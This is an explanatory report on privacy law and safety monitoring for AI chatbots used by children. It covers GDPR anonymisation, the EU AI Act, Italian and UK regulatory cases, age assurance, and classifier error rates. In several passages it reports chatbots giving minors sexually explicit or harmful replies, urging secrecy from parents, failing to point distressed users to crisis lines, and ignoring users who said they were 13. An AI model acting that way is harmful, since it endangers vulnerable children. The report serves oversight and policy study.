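Before processing data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk, a company must write a data protection impact assessment. In it, the company describes the processing, explains why it is necessary, and sets out the risks and the measures against them. A companion chatbot that teenagers use would almost certainly need an assessment, and if the remaining risk is high, the company must consult the regulator before going ahead. Luka produced an assessment, but it was undated and unsigned, so Luka could not use it to prove that it had considered these matters before February 2023. A safety team can also use the assessment to record why it needs full text for one kind of failure and only counts for another.

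Users may ask for deletion, and the company normally has a month to respond. It must comply if, for instance, it no longer needs the data or the user has withdrawn the consent it relied on. Users can also have data deleted if it was collected when offering an online service directly to them as children, even if they are now adults. Unlike COPPA, the GDPR has exceptions that can preserve evidence. A company may keep what it needs for legal claims, which would cover a chat log like the one in dispute between Adam Raine's parents and OpenAI. It may also keep data for research or statistics, with safeguards, if deletion would seriously impair the work.

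If a company relies on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing conversations, users can also object. The company must then stop processing their data unless it has compelling grounds that override the user's interests. It would hardly have compelling grounds to keep one ordinary conversation among a million, because removing it would barely change a prevalence estimate. It would have a much stronger case for keeping the only known example of a new failure.

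### When a summary stops being personal data

Once data is anonymous, the GDPR no longer applies. The developer can keep it forever, share it and ignore requests to delete it. In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, adopted draft guidance on this, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. The guidelines set three tests, and data that passes all three can safely be treated as anonymous.

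- **No record isolation.** The data contains no combination of values that belongs to one person only. A table with one row per pupil will usually fail, since only one pupil may be 12, speak Polish at home and have used the tutor after midnight.
- **No linkage.** Nobody can match the data to information about the same person held elsewhere. A list of flagged conversations by school and date might match an absence register.
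- **No inference.** Nobody can draw a conclusion from the data that is both specific and meaningful. It is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it could affect that person's rights or interests and depends on the data itself, so that general knowledge would not have supplied it.

The last test matters most for totals and summaries, which contain no individual records. The guidelines suggest removing one person's data, producing the summary again, and checking whether the conclusion still follows. If a teacher can work out from a report that Anna talked to the tutor about self-harm, but cannot do so from a version that leaves out her conversations, the report reveals something about Anna. If the report shows that most 14-year-olds ask about exams, the teacher may guess that Anna does too, but would have guessed the same without her data.

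Totals that each look harmless can fail this test when combined. In one of the EDPB's examples, a company reveals that its six engineers earn €550,000 in total, and an internal report shows that the five in one team earn €480,000. Anyone with both documents can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. Safety statistics can expose individuals in the same way. If a school district reports 47 pupils with flagged conversations, and a second table that omits one small school reports 46, exactly one pupil at that school had flagged conversations, and the staff may well know who.

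A large count can also reveal something about each person if it covers the whole group. The guidelines give the example of a staff survey that the whole team answered, in which nobody scored the company's culture above 3 out of 5, so the manager learns that every member is critical of it. A class report showing that all 12 pupils had a flagged conversation would have the same effect.

Information is personal data only if it relates to a person, so some counts of a model's mistakes are not personal data. For example, the number of times an AI tutor got long division wrong last month is information about the tutor. Counts of harmful replies to messages about suicide raise more privacy concerns, since each case implies something about a user.

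The draft departs most from the regulators' 2014 opinion by judging anonymity separately for each holder of the data. Slaughter and May's *Anonymous to whom?* explains that the older opinion expected companies to eliminate every means of re-identification, including by destroying the original identifiers. Under the new approach, a detailed table could be anonymous for a university that receives it but still be personal data for the developer, which holds the logs and can look up who is behind each figure. But if the developer can identify the users, transcripts with the names removed are also personal data for a contractor working on the developer's behalf.

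A contractual promise not to re-identify anyone is not enough to pass the tests, and the EDPB warns against arguing that nobody would be motivated to try. It expects AI agents to make re-identification easier. However, the risk of re-identification need not be zero, only insignificant, and data that fails one test may still prove anonymous after closer analysis. Full transcripts are unlikely to pass, because long and detailed records are the easiest to trace. Anthropic already checks the usage summaries it releases against the three tests, according to its *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026).

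Anonymising data also counts as processing, so the developer needs a legal basis for it, and a second justification if the conversations are sensitive. The EDPB adds that a company relying on legitimate interests has a stronger case if it anonymises the data immediately and deletes the original. But deleting the original also removes the text a safety team would need to check whether its classifier was right.

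All this could still change. The public consultation closed on 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026).

### The AI Act's duties to log and monitor

The AI Act, by contrast, will require some developers to keep records. Its logging rules cover "high-risk" systems, which in education are those that decide admissions, evaluate learning, assess what level of schooling someone should receive, or monitor tests for cheating. An AI tutor that marks work and uses the marks to steer what a pupil learns next would probably qualify, while one that only explains fractions on request probably would not. Companion chatbots like Replika are not listed as a category, so the logging rules may not cover the products that have caused the most alarm about children.

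A high-risk system must automatically record events that help identify risks and monitor how it is working. The developer and the school must each keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The Act does not expressly require the logs to include the text of conversations. A developer could argue that times, model versions and classifier results are enough, and data minimisation would support that argument. But such a log would record that something went wrong without preserving what the model wrote.

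Developers of high-risk systems must also collect and analyse performance data for as long as the system is in use, and report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of becoming aware of them. These duties do not yet apply to AI tutors in schools, because an amending regulation delayed the high-risk rules. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* (2026) reports that the regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, days before those rules were due to apply. Euronews (2025) had listed the evaluation of school exams among the uses the delay would cover. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates and explains that the delay was meant to let companies have the technical standards before they had to comply.

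| Duty | Whom it binds | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Record events and keep the logs for six months | Developers and users of stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in education | From 2 December 2027 |
| Monitor after release and report serious incidents | Developers of the same systems | In practice from the same date, because the duty depends on the high-risk classification |
| The same duties for high-risk AI built into products, which may include some toys | Developers and users of those systems | From 2 August 2028 |
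| Track and report serious incidents | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025 |

A system already on the market when the rules start to apply to it is covered only if its design later changes significantly, although systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline. The duty on general-purpose models therefore matters most now. It can apply to the model behind a popular chatbot, but it concerns serious incidents and does not require the developer to store every conversation in case one occurs.

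The Act's ban on inferring emotions in schools has applied since February 2025, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons. The European Commission reads it as covering inferences from faces, voices and other biometric data. Under this reading, the ban doesn't cover a classifier that detects distress in a pupil's typed messages, but one that detects distress in her voice would need to qualify for an exception.

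From December 2027, developers of high-risk systems will be able to cite a legal obligation as grounds for keeping the logs that the Act requires. Keeping anything more, including full text to discover unforeseen failures, will still need a justification under the GDPR.

### Italy's decisions on Replika and ChatGPT

The Garante blocked Replika in Italy in February 2023. At the time, the service asked new users for their name, email address and gender, but not their age. It did nothing when users said they were children, and it gave children unsuitable replies, some of them sexually explicit. The authority later let the service return on conditions that included a plan for keeping out under-18s and a way for users to report inappropriate replies.

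In its decision of April 2025, the Garante found that the company had not identified its legal bases, had informed users poorly and had lacked age checks. The Garante fined the company €5 million, and an appeal was pending, according to its *AI* press release of May 2025. The newer age checks also had flaws. Users could sign up with a false date of birth and then enter the real one in their profile without losing access. Users who were refused could try again in a private browser window with a different email address.

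Although the Garante is a privacy regulator, one of its remedies would require Luka to analyse its users' conversations more closely. It faulted the company because its software asked users to confirm their age only if they said outright that they were under 18, and ignored other clear signs in what they wrote. The investigators also noticed that users could flag replies as inappropriate, but could not establish what the company did with the reports.

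The case against ChatGPT began when a fault on 20 March 2023 let some users see the titles of other people's conversations. Within ten days the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, had temporarily banned the service from using Italians' data. In November 2024 it fined OpenAI €15 million, alleging, among other things, that the company had trained its models without a proper legal basis, had failed to report the breach and had no system for checking users' ages.

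A Rome court annulled the fine on 18 March 2026 on the first of OpenAI's ten grounds of appeal, without considering any of these allegations. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) reports that the court held the Garante had lost its authority to finish the case because Ireland's regulator had recognised OpenAI's Dublin subsidiary as the company's main EU office in February 2024, nine months before the Italian decision. Under the GDPR, a company answers chiefly to the regulator of the country where it has its main EU office.

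The ruling does not decide whether OpenAI handled children's conversations lawfully, which is now a question for the Irish regulator. Luka's position was different because it gave no evidence of the office it claimed to have in the Netherlands. Without such an office, each country's regulator can act on its own territory.

### How the United Kingdom differs

The United Kingdom kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so the steps above are largely the same there. The UK also has a children's code, which the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) has applied since September 2021. The code covers online services that under-18s are likely to use, even if they are not the intended audience. A company that knows many children use its chatbot could not avoid the code by banning them in its terms. The ICO and the courts must take the code into account, although it is not a statute.

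Its fifteen standards turn general principles into design instructions. Companies must treat the child's best interests as a primary consideration, set privacy settings to high by default, and collect only the data needed for the parts of the service the child is knowingly using. Profiling must be off by default unless there is a compelling reason for it, which can include safeguarding. A developer can therefore run a self-harm classifier on children's messages, but should not reuse its results to keep the children chatting longer.

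A 2025 statute goes further than the GDPR by listing the safeguarding of a vulnerable person, including anyone under 18, as a recognised legitimate interest. A company that needs to process data for that purpose no longer has to weigh its interest against the child's. This easily covers acting on one child's alarming conversation. Storing every child's conversations to study how a model fails is harder to justify on this ground, because the company would have to show that safeguarding requires it, and health data still needs a second justification.

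The ICO's main case on children and chatbots concerned My AI, which Snap had added to its messaging app Snapchat. In October 2023 the regulator said in a preliminary notice that Snap appeared not to have properly assessed the risks to users, including those aged 13 to 17, before the launch. Snap revised its impact assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a fine.

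## Establishing age, and the duties that follow

A developer that wants to apply rules for children, or to count how often its chatbot harms them, must first determine which users are children. Methods for doing this are called age assurance. A service can accept the age users give, or it can examine more data about them, which often means examining a child's data before any parent has agreed.

### Four methods and their errors

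| Method | Data it takes in | What the service learns | Main errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-declaration | A typed date of birth or a ticked box | The age the user claims | Children who want the adult version can lie |
| Document check | A photo of an identity document, usually with a selfie to compare | An exact date of birth | Borrowed documents, and users who have none |
| Facial estimation | A live image of the face | An estimated age or range | Misses by a few years in either direction |
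| Prediction from behaviour | Topics, times of use, age of the account | A likely age group | Children who use the service as adults do, and the reverse |

The error rate of self-declaration depends on what a child gains by lying. Document checks are precise, but they are better at proving that someone is an adult than that someone is a child, because many younger teenagers have no government identity document.

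Facial age estimation is least reliable for people close to the age limit. In tests published in 2024 by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, the better programs were wrong by about three years on average on visa photographs. If such errors follow a bell curve centered on zero, a program will estimate that someone who has just turned 17 is 18 or older about 40% of the time. A service can cut that figure to about 2% by requiring an estimated age of at least 25, but roughly 86% of 21-year-olds would then have to show a document.

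### ChatGPT's age prediction

In January 2026, OpenAI began predicting users' ages from their behaviour on ChatGPT's consumer plans. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), the model uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time, and the age the user has given. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* also lists general topics of conversation. If the company is unsure of a user's age, it defaults to the safer version of ChatGPT. Constantin's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) reports that since August this version has been ChatGPT for Teens, which users get automatically if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if the system estimates that they are under 18.

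Adults whose age the system misjudges can verify it through Persona, an outside company that asks for a live selfie, an identity document or both. Persona deletes these within seven days. OpenAI never receives the images, but it receives and stores a date of birth or an age prediction.

OpenAI's explanations give no error rates. The only public figure comes from a Wall Street Journal report on the company's plan, since postponed, for an "Adult Mode" with erotic content. According to The Decoder's account of that report, the system had classified minors as adults in roughly 12% of cases. The Decoder puts the number of under-18s using ChatGPT at about 100 million a week, so if the rate held across all of them, about 12 million would be getting the adult version. Sherwood News also gives 12%, but it takes the figure from the same report, so it is not a second measurement. It is unclear how OpenAI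 established the true ages, or whether the rate has changed since.

Adults have complained of the opposite mistake, being classified as minors. TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes users who were placed in the teen version and felt that the process for leaving it invaded their privacy. There is no published rate for this error. A developer can nearly always miss fewer children by misclassifying more adults as minors.

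*ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe* (Fowler, 2026) describes a more basic failure, found in an outside test in October 2026. Over a week, testers used accounts registered to adults to send roughly 1,000 prompts about puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. None of the accounts switched to the teen version. The testers then wrote repeatedly that they were 13. The chatbot acknowledged this in a reply, but the accounts stayed classified as adult.

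The test does not refute the 12% figure, because a system that relies on the age of an account and on long-term habits may need more than a week, and a tester's habits may not resemble a child's. But a system does not need weeks of data to interpret "I am 13". The Garante had faulted Replika for reacting only when users said outright that they were minors, and on this evidence ChatGPT did not react even then.

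### What the errors do to privacy and to the figures

If a service mistakes a child for an adult, she loses the protections of children's rules, and the company keeps her conversations under its adult terms without a parent's consent. If it mistakes an adult for a child, he loses features and can get them back only by showing his face or passport to a stranger.

Both errors also distort safety statistics. In the hypothetical service described earlier, minors hold 1,000,000 conversations a month and 20 of them contain a certain harmful reply. Suppose that adults hold another 9,000,000 and receive 18 such replies. Suppose also that the service labels 12% of minors' conversations as adult and 5% of adults' conversations as minor. On average its figures will look like this:

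| | True figure | Figure by label |
|---|---|---|
| Minors' conversations | 1,000,000 | 1,330,000 |
| Harmful replies to minors | 20 | 18.5 |
| Rate for minors | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 72,000 |
| Adults' conversations | 9,000,000 | 8,670,000 |
| Harmful replies to adults | 18 | 19.5 |
| Rate for adults | 1 in 500,000 | 1 in 445,000 |

Minors receive the harmful reply at ten times the adult rate, but the ratio calculated from the age labels is only about six. A third of the conversations labelled as minors' belong to adults. The small error rate for adults causes most of the understatement, because adults far outnumber minors.

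A developer that knows both error rates can correct the count. It takes the 18.5 labelled cases, subtracts 5% of all 38 cases, and divides by the difference between 88% and 5%. The result is 20, the true number. But to learn the error rates, it needs a sample of users whose ages it has established some other way.

The correction also assumes that the system's errors are unrelated to the harm, which is doubtful. Children misclassified as adults use the adult version, which has weaker protections. If they receive the harmful reply three times as often as other minors, the true number of cases among minors rises from 20 to about 25. The extra cases are all labelled as adult, so the labelled count for minors stays at 18.5 and the corrected figure stays at about 20. Predicting age from conversation topics could worsen this undercount. The model may classify a 15-year-old as an adult if she never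 mentions school and writes about despair at 2 a.m., and a safety team would especially want to count her conversation as a child's.

### The FTC's policy statement

An age check may collect personal information from a child under 13, which COPPA forbids without a parent's consent. Read literally, the statute would require a company to get a parent's consent before checking whether the user is young enough to need it.

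In its COPPA enforcement policy statement of 25 February 2026, the FTC promised not to bring a COPPA case against a general-audience or mixed-audience service for collecting data without consent to determine users' ages, if the service meets six conditions. The service must use the data only for that purpose, delete it promptly, keep it secure and describe the practice in its privacy policy. It may share the data only with companies that it has taken reasonable steps to vet and that have given written assurances. It must also take reasonable steps to choose a method likely to give "reasonably accurate results". The FTC set no accuracy threshold, so a company can't tell whether a method that misses 12% of minors would be acceptable.

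The promise does not cover services aimed primarily at children, such as Bondu's toys, which must treat every user as a child anyway. It also doesn't remove the duties that follow from learning a user's age. If a check identifies a user as 11, the operator has actual knowledge and COPPA applies in full, while a competitor that never checks may have no such duties. In IAPP's *FTC policy statement signals COPPA enforcement flexibility around age verification practices*, Julie Dawson of Yoti, which sells age checks, calls this the "'actual knowledge' paradox" and hopes the FTC's planned review of the COPPA rule will begin to undo it.

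A system that reports only "under 18", as ChatGPT's does, gives its operator a reason to apply teenage protections without identifying anyone as under 13. This suits a company that wants to protect young users without taking on COPPA's duties, but it means that any statistics group the youngest children with 17-year-olds.

### New York's law

New York will require age checks from 1 January 2027, under a law Governor Kathy Hochul signed on 28 October 2026. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) forbids operators to provide minors with twelve "unsafe AI companion features". These include claiming to have human emotions, flattering the user, promoting self-harm, and encouraging a child to keep the conversations secret. The law's definition of a companion covers most general chatbots but exempts limited tools such as customer service bots.

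An operator may offer these features only to a user it has checked and found not to be a minor. Until the state's attorney general issues detailed rules, the operator may take a user's word about their age only if they claim to be under 18. The operator must offer more than one way to check age, and at least one must either work without government identification or let the user stay anonymous to the operator. The maximum penalty is $25,000 per violation.

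The law requires operators to check users' ages, but it defines a protected minor as someone the operator actually knows is a minor, which seems to make checking everyone else unnecessary. The Business Council, an employers' group, pointed out this contradiction in *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, a memo opposing an earlier version of the bill. The law firm Fox Rothschild reads the final text as shifting the burden to the operator despite the "actual knowledge" wording. That is probably right, because the duty to check is a separate condition.

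One of the twelve features concerns memory. A chatbot may not use what a minor told it about her health or personal life more than twelve hours earlier, or in any previous session. At the signing, Hochul said chatbots would no longer be allowed to "keep" such information (LaCasse, *New York's governor signs youth AI chatbot safety bill*). The law restricts use of the information but does not expressly forbid storing it, so a developer can probably still keep logs for safety review. But the developer may have to stop the chatbot from treating a girl more carefully today because she mentioned self-harm last week.

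### Reporting harm by age after deleting the age data

New York requires operators to use information collected for an age check only for that purpose and to delete it immediately after the attempt. A developer can still report harm to minors and adults separately if it may keep the result of the check, a label of "minor" or "adult" on the account. The law does not expressly address that label, but forbidding it would make little sense, since the service would then have to check every user again at every visit.

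Whether the developer may use the label for safety statistics is less certain. The label is a conclusion drawn from the collected data, so one can argue that the limit on purpose does not reach it. On a stricter reading, counting harmful replies to minors is a second purpose. The exception for legal compliance covers only New York and federal law, and a developer that needed the figures for a Californian audit could not rely on it. (Persona's seven days may also be too long for a law that says "immediately".)

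A cautious developer could count flagged replies by age group as they occur. When a classifier flags a reply, the system adds one to that month's total for minors or for adults, and stores the conversation without an age. Nobody can recheck these totals later, so if the company finds that its age model failed to identify a fifth of 16-year-olds as minors, it cannot recount last year's cases. It also cannot separate 13-year-olds from 17-year-olds unless it chose those age bands beforehand.

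A date of birth allows all of this, but the company must then hold one for every verified user. Age predictions fall somewhere between. ChatGPT's prediction for an account can change, so an account may be classed as an adult's in March and a teenager's in May, and the company must decide whether to reclassify the March incidents. It should state its choice alongside any published series of figures, because otherwise a change in the age model will look like a change in the harm.

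### What developers must detect and report

California's SB 243 contains the clearest reporting duty. It covers companion chatbots, which the California Senate Judiciary Committee summarises as systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several interactions. From 1 July 2027, their operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Skadden's *New California ‘Companion Chatbot’ Law Imposes Disclosure, Safety Protocol and Annual Reporting* (2025) says the reports must include the number of times the operator referred users to a crisis service, and its protocols for detecting and responding to suicidal thoughts and for preventing replies about suicide. The reports must not contain identifiers or personal information. The office will post data from them online, according to LegiScan's *CA SB243*.

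The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims notes that operators will need records good enough to count referrals. They can do this with a running total, without keeping conversations. The list does not include a breakdown by age, so the public will not learn how many referrals went to children.

The number will also be hard to interpret, because it counts the referrals the chatbot made rather than the referrals users needed. In the October test, clinicians had marked the prompts that called for a crisis resource. ChatGPT named a hotline in 33% of its replies to those prompts before the teen version launched and in 23% afterwards. At those rates, if 1,000 users sent such messages each year, the reported total would drop from 330 to 230, and a reader might conclude that fewer people were in distress. The state would need to know how many referrals the chatbot should have made, which requires someone to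 read conversations the chatbot did not flag.

New York's law has no comparable reporting duty. It forbids certain replies and leaves the operator to find out whether its model produces them. The attorney general collects complaints through a website. A developer could comply by testing its model before release and never looking at real use, but it would risk penalties of $25,000 a violation. A second Californian law, signed in September 2026, requires more evidence from developers, who must assess the risks to children, show how they tried to remove them and submit to an independent audit, according to ABC News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (2026).

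Other states are following. LaCasse counts twelve with chatbot safety laws by July, and the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) lists nearly 126 bills in 37 states this year.

Congress had passed no chatbot statute by late October. Four federal proposals matter most:

- The KIDS Act, the House package that also carries COPPA 2.0, still needs the Senate.
- The GUARD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors and require chatbots to verify every user's age.
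- The CHATBOT Act, from Senators Ted Cruz and Brian Schatz, dates from April 2026. It would let parents set time limits, adjust privacy settings and switch off rewards and notifications.
- The SAFE BOTS Act, a House bill, would make chatbots tell minors that they are not human and point them to crisis services.

Like COPPA 2.0, all four bills will lapse in January unless they become law. The GUARD Act would change safety data most. It would give developers every user's age, then remove all minors except those who got past the age check from the companion products where harm to them most needs measuring.

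### The FTC's inquiry

The FTC can demand information that no state report will contain. In September 2025 it ordered Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI to explain how their chatbots affect children. It asked how the companies measure, test and monitor for negative impacts before and after release, how they enforce age restrictions, and how they use or share personal information from conversations. Full answers would show whether any of the seven companies can count harmful replies to minors.

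The study's findings may not become public soon. Studies of this kind have no specific law-enforcement purpose, and DLA Piper (2025) warns that the agency often takes years to review the material and approve a report. Lawsuits may produce evidence sooner. Eight states sued OpenAI in October 2026, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults.

### Objections to age checks, and the replies

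The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes checking everyone's age and argues that legislators are copying a policy that already failed on social media. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that it is backwards to protect children by forcing chatbots to collect more personal information. Ambrose wants Congress to require phones and computers to offer a "child flag" that a parent would set once on the device. Apps with age-restricted content would have to check for it.

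The flag would expose much less than a passport scan, and a developer could use it to sort its statistics. But it is optional, and only about half of the parents in Pew's survey thought their teenager used chatbots. Flagged accounts would come mostly from families already paying attention. Other children would be counted as adults, so the figures for children would probably look better than they should.

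The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, objects even to the bill that relies on parents. In *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*, Mullin (2026) calls the bill a one-size-fits-all mandate for how teenagers access AI. EFF has long opposed mandatory age checks in general, because they end anonymous use and create stores of identity data that can leak. People ask chatbots about pregnancy, debt and sexuality partly because they don't have to give their names.

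Supporters accept that age checks reduce privacy. 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification* quotes a statement in which OpenAI called identity checks "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthy one. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, said that COPPA should not impede "the most child protective technology to emerge in decades", according to the law firm Pillsbury. Common Sense Media, whose institute ran the October test, backed New York's bill, and its founder called for "privacy-protective age assurance" in the New York State Senate announcement.

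New York requires that one method of establishing age avoid government identification or preserve the user's anonymity, which addresses part of EFF's complaint. A user could prove her age to an outside company that tells the service only that she is an adult. That company still sees her face or document, and she has to trust it to delete them. ChatGPT first tries to predict age from behaviour, which requires no new information from the user but involves analysing how she uses the service and what she talks about.

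## Screening conversations, human review and alerts

After a service decides whether to treat a user as a child or an adult, software screens the user's messages and the model's replies. The results determine which conversations the company's safety staff are likely to review, and sometimes whether a parent or the police hear about them.

### From a message to an alert

When a 15-year-old writes to ChatGPT that her family would be better off without her, a classifier scores the message in several categories, such as self-harm and violence, and flags it if a score exceeds the threshold for its category. OpenAI offers other companies a version of this tool for free and suggests using the scores to filter content, send it for review or act against an account. The tool accepts text and images but not audio, so the maker of a talking toy would have to transcribe a child's speech before screening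 it.

When a message or an answer seems to break the rules, OpenAI usually warns the user or blocks the model from responding, according to its *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*. It may also stop the user from sharing the chat, and it bans accounts only for egregious behaviour. A girl in distress has broken no rule, and OpenAI wants ChatGPT to keep talking to her, calm her and point her to a crisis line or someone she trusts.

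OpenAI has developed "safety summaries", short notes that let the model take into account signs of risk from earlier conversations. New York's twelve-hour limit may restrict their use for teenagers there.

If the system flags a conversation, a person may read it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) says that trained reviewers look at the flagged exchange, the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act against the account or pass the case to colleagues for a deeper investigation. If those colleagues see an imminent and credible risk to other people, the company tells the police. If a teenager may harm herself, reviewers can alert a parent whose account is linked to hers.

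A flag may also lead the company to keep the text longer. OpenAI deletes a chat within 30 days after the user clears it, unless it has already de-identified the chat or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If the girl deletes the conversation the next morning, it disappears from her screen, but the company may still hold a copy.

Users can also report a bad reply themselves, though this route looks unreliable. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, posed as a 13-year-old girl in Dublin and reported harmful ChatGPT output through OpenAI's web form for EU users. It published the result as *OpenAI fails to respond to 19 out of 20 reports*. The test was small, but few 13-year-olds would have reached the form.

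Most of these screening systems monitor the user. Categories such as self-harm identify a conversation's topic, but the model's reply in a conversation about self-harm may be excellent. Conversely, a reply telling a girl not to worry her mother may contain no wording that a classifier would flag. To detect misbehaviour by the model, a developer needs a classifier that judges the reply in light of the user's message, which is harder than identifying a topic.

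### Why most flags are wrong

The hypothetical service has 20 harmful replies to find among minors' 1,000,000 monthly conversations. A classifier with 90% sensitivity flags 90% of real cases, and 99.9% specificity means that it leaves 99.9% of harmless conversations unflagged. It therefore flags 18 of the 20 harmful replies and about 1,000 of the other 999,980 conversations. Of the roughly 1,018 flags, 18 are correct, which is less than 2%.

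Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error and increases the other. The figures below are invented, but any classifier involves this trade-off.

| Threshold | Sensitivity | Specificity | Bad replies flagged | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 95% | 99% | 19 | About 10,000 | 0.2% |
| Middle | 90% | 99.9% | 18 | About 1,000 | 1.8% |
| High | 60% | 99.99% | 12 | About 100 | 11% |

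If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flag, the low threshold requires about 500 hours of review a month, the middle one 51 and the high one under six. The low threshold finds only one more case than the middle one but exposes about 9,000 more harmless conversations to a stranger. For a company that cares about both safety and privacy, the middle threshold is probably the best of the three, even though 98% of its flags are false alarms.

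A single accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The lawyers for Adam Raine's parents cite OpenAI's documentation for the claim that its moderation tool detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy. In the hypothetical service, a classifier that never flagged anything would be 99.998% accurate, because it would be wrong only about the 20 cases it was meant to catch.

A larger share of flags is correct when the target is more common. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If 0.15% of the hypothetical conversations contained such signs, there would be 1,500 of them. The 90% classifier would flag 1,350 of these alongside its 1,000 false alarms, so more than half of its flags would be correct. Screening for children in distress is therefore much easier than screening for rare failures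 by the model, and success at the first is little evidence of success at the second.

To find known images of child sexual abuse, companies compare a digital fingerprint of each upload with a list of fingerprints, and a match is nearly always correct. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* records 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for such material in the first half of 2026. Companies can't use this method to find replies that subtly encourage secrecy, because no list of fingerprints exists for them.

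A second, more careful model can check the flags before any person sees them. If it keeps 90% of the real cases and removes 95% of the false alarms, about 16 real cases and 50 false alarms remain, so about a quarter of the remaining flags are right. This is a large gain for privacy, but it depends on the two models making different mistakes, and models trained on similar text may well wrongly flag the same song lyric.

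A developer that keeps only counts sees 1,018 flags and can't tell whether 18 or 900 of them are correct, so it can't calculate these percentages. Someone has to read a sample of the flagged conversations. Even 100 flags chosen at random may not be enough, since there is about a 15% chance that they include none of the 18 real cases. Reviewing flags also can't find the two real cases that the classifier missed, which matters when a developer estimates how common the failure is.

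A developer could test the classifier without using children's chats by running it on invented conversations or on those of adults who agreed to take part, and both are worth doing first. But false alarms come largely from slang and jokes that someone inventing a teenager's messages wouldn't think to include. At some point, a person has to read real flagged text, or the developer has to trust a false-alarm rate from another source.

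### Who may read a minor's conversation

OpenAI says authorised staff or contractors may open a personal chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to support the user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve the model's performance, unless the user has opted out of this last use. The company logs every access.

OpenAI's *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* shows that the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on by default for a teenager whose account is linked to a parent's. Unless someone turns it off, a contractor may read an ordinary chat about homework or a crush, even if it wasn't flagged and raised no safety concern. Parents are not allowed to read these chats.

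The other large developers set different limits. The table gives OpenAI's rules as of late 2026 and the other three companies' policies as of 2025.

| Company | Minimum age for a personal account | When a person may read a personal chat | Education accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 13 | For the four reasons above | No training by default, and much narrower staff access |
| Google | 13, or younger if a parent sets up the account | Reviewers read a sample of saved chats to improve the product | No human review for training |
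| Anthropic | 18 | To enforce its usage policy, or after the user sends feedback | No training by default |
| Meta | 13 | Its terms allow "automated or manual" review of conversations with its AI | No school version of its assistant |

Google's policy for Gemini protected teenagers by leaving chat saving off by default for users under 18, while it saved adults' chats unless they opted out. Reviewers drew on saved chats, and once they had read one, Google could keep it for up to three years, detached from the account, even if the user deleted their own copy.

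Anthropic avoids the question by excluding minors from its own app and closing accounts that appear to belong to them. It could keep a conversation its classifiers flagged for up to two years, and the classifier's score for up to seven. Once the conversation was deleted, the company could no longer check the score against it. Banning minors also leaves a developer with little evidence of how its model treats them, though other companies may build products for children on the same model.

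Education accounts are the most private. OpenAI groups ChatGPT Edu, its version for universities, with its version for large companies. It does not train on data from either by default, and the customer decides how long to keep the data. OpenAI can still run classifiers that label the text without reproducing any of it. According to a guide by the software company Usercentrics, staff may open a chat in the corporate version only to resolve an incident, to recover a conversation with explicit permission or where the law requires it. It is unclear whether one harmful reply counts as an "incident". If it does not, staff may not open the chat to check whether a classifier labeled it correctly.

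Universities do not necessarily fill the gap. Stanislaus State's *What are the privacy and security policies for ChatGPT?* says that the California State University system collects only basic statistics and does not monitor individual conversations. CU Boulder's *ChatGPT Edu* says that technical staff at the University of Colorado cannot view conversations either, although officials can request particular data through legal processes. This is the right arrangement for most adult students. But a first-year student may be 17, and a student-data agreement that OpenAI (2025) signed in December 2025 makes the institution responsible for ensuring that minors have a parent's consent.

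### The order to keep deleted chats

For part of 2025 OpenAI could not delete most conversations even when users asked. The New York Times and other publishers were suing it for copyright infringement, and they argued that people who used ChatGPT to get around paywalls might be deleting the evidence. On 13 May 2025 Ona Wang, a magistrate judge in New York, ordered the company to preserve all output that it would otherwise have deleted. OpenAI objected that this broke its promises to users, but the district judge, Sidney Stein, upheld the order in June.

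The order covered the free version of ChatGPT, the Plus, Pro and Team plans, and most companies that built products on OpenAI's models. It made no exception for teenagers, but it did not cover ChatGPT Enterprise, ChatGPT Edu, or business customers whose contracts already required OpenAI to store none of their data. OpenAI therefore had to keep a student's deleted chats if she had used her own account, but not if she had used her university's.

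The parties later agreed to end it, and the duty to keep newly deleted chats stopped on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to hold what it had already set aside and keep preserving chats from certain accounts the publishers had identified. In November Wang ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million de-identified conversations, and Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

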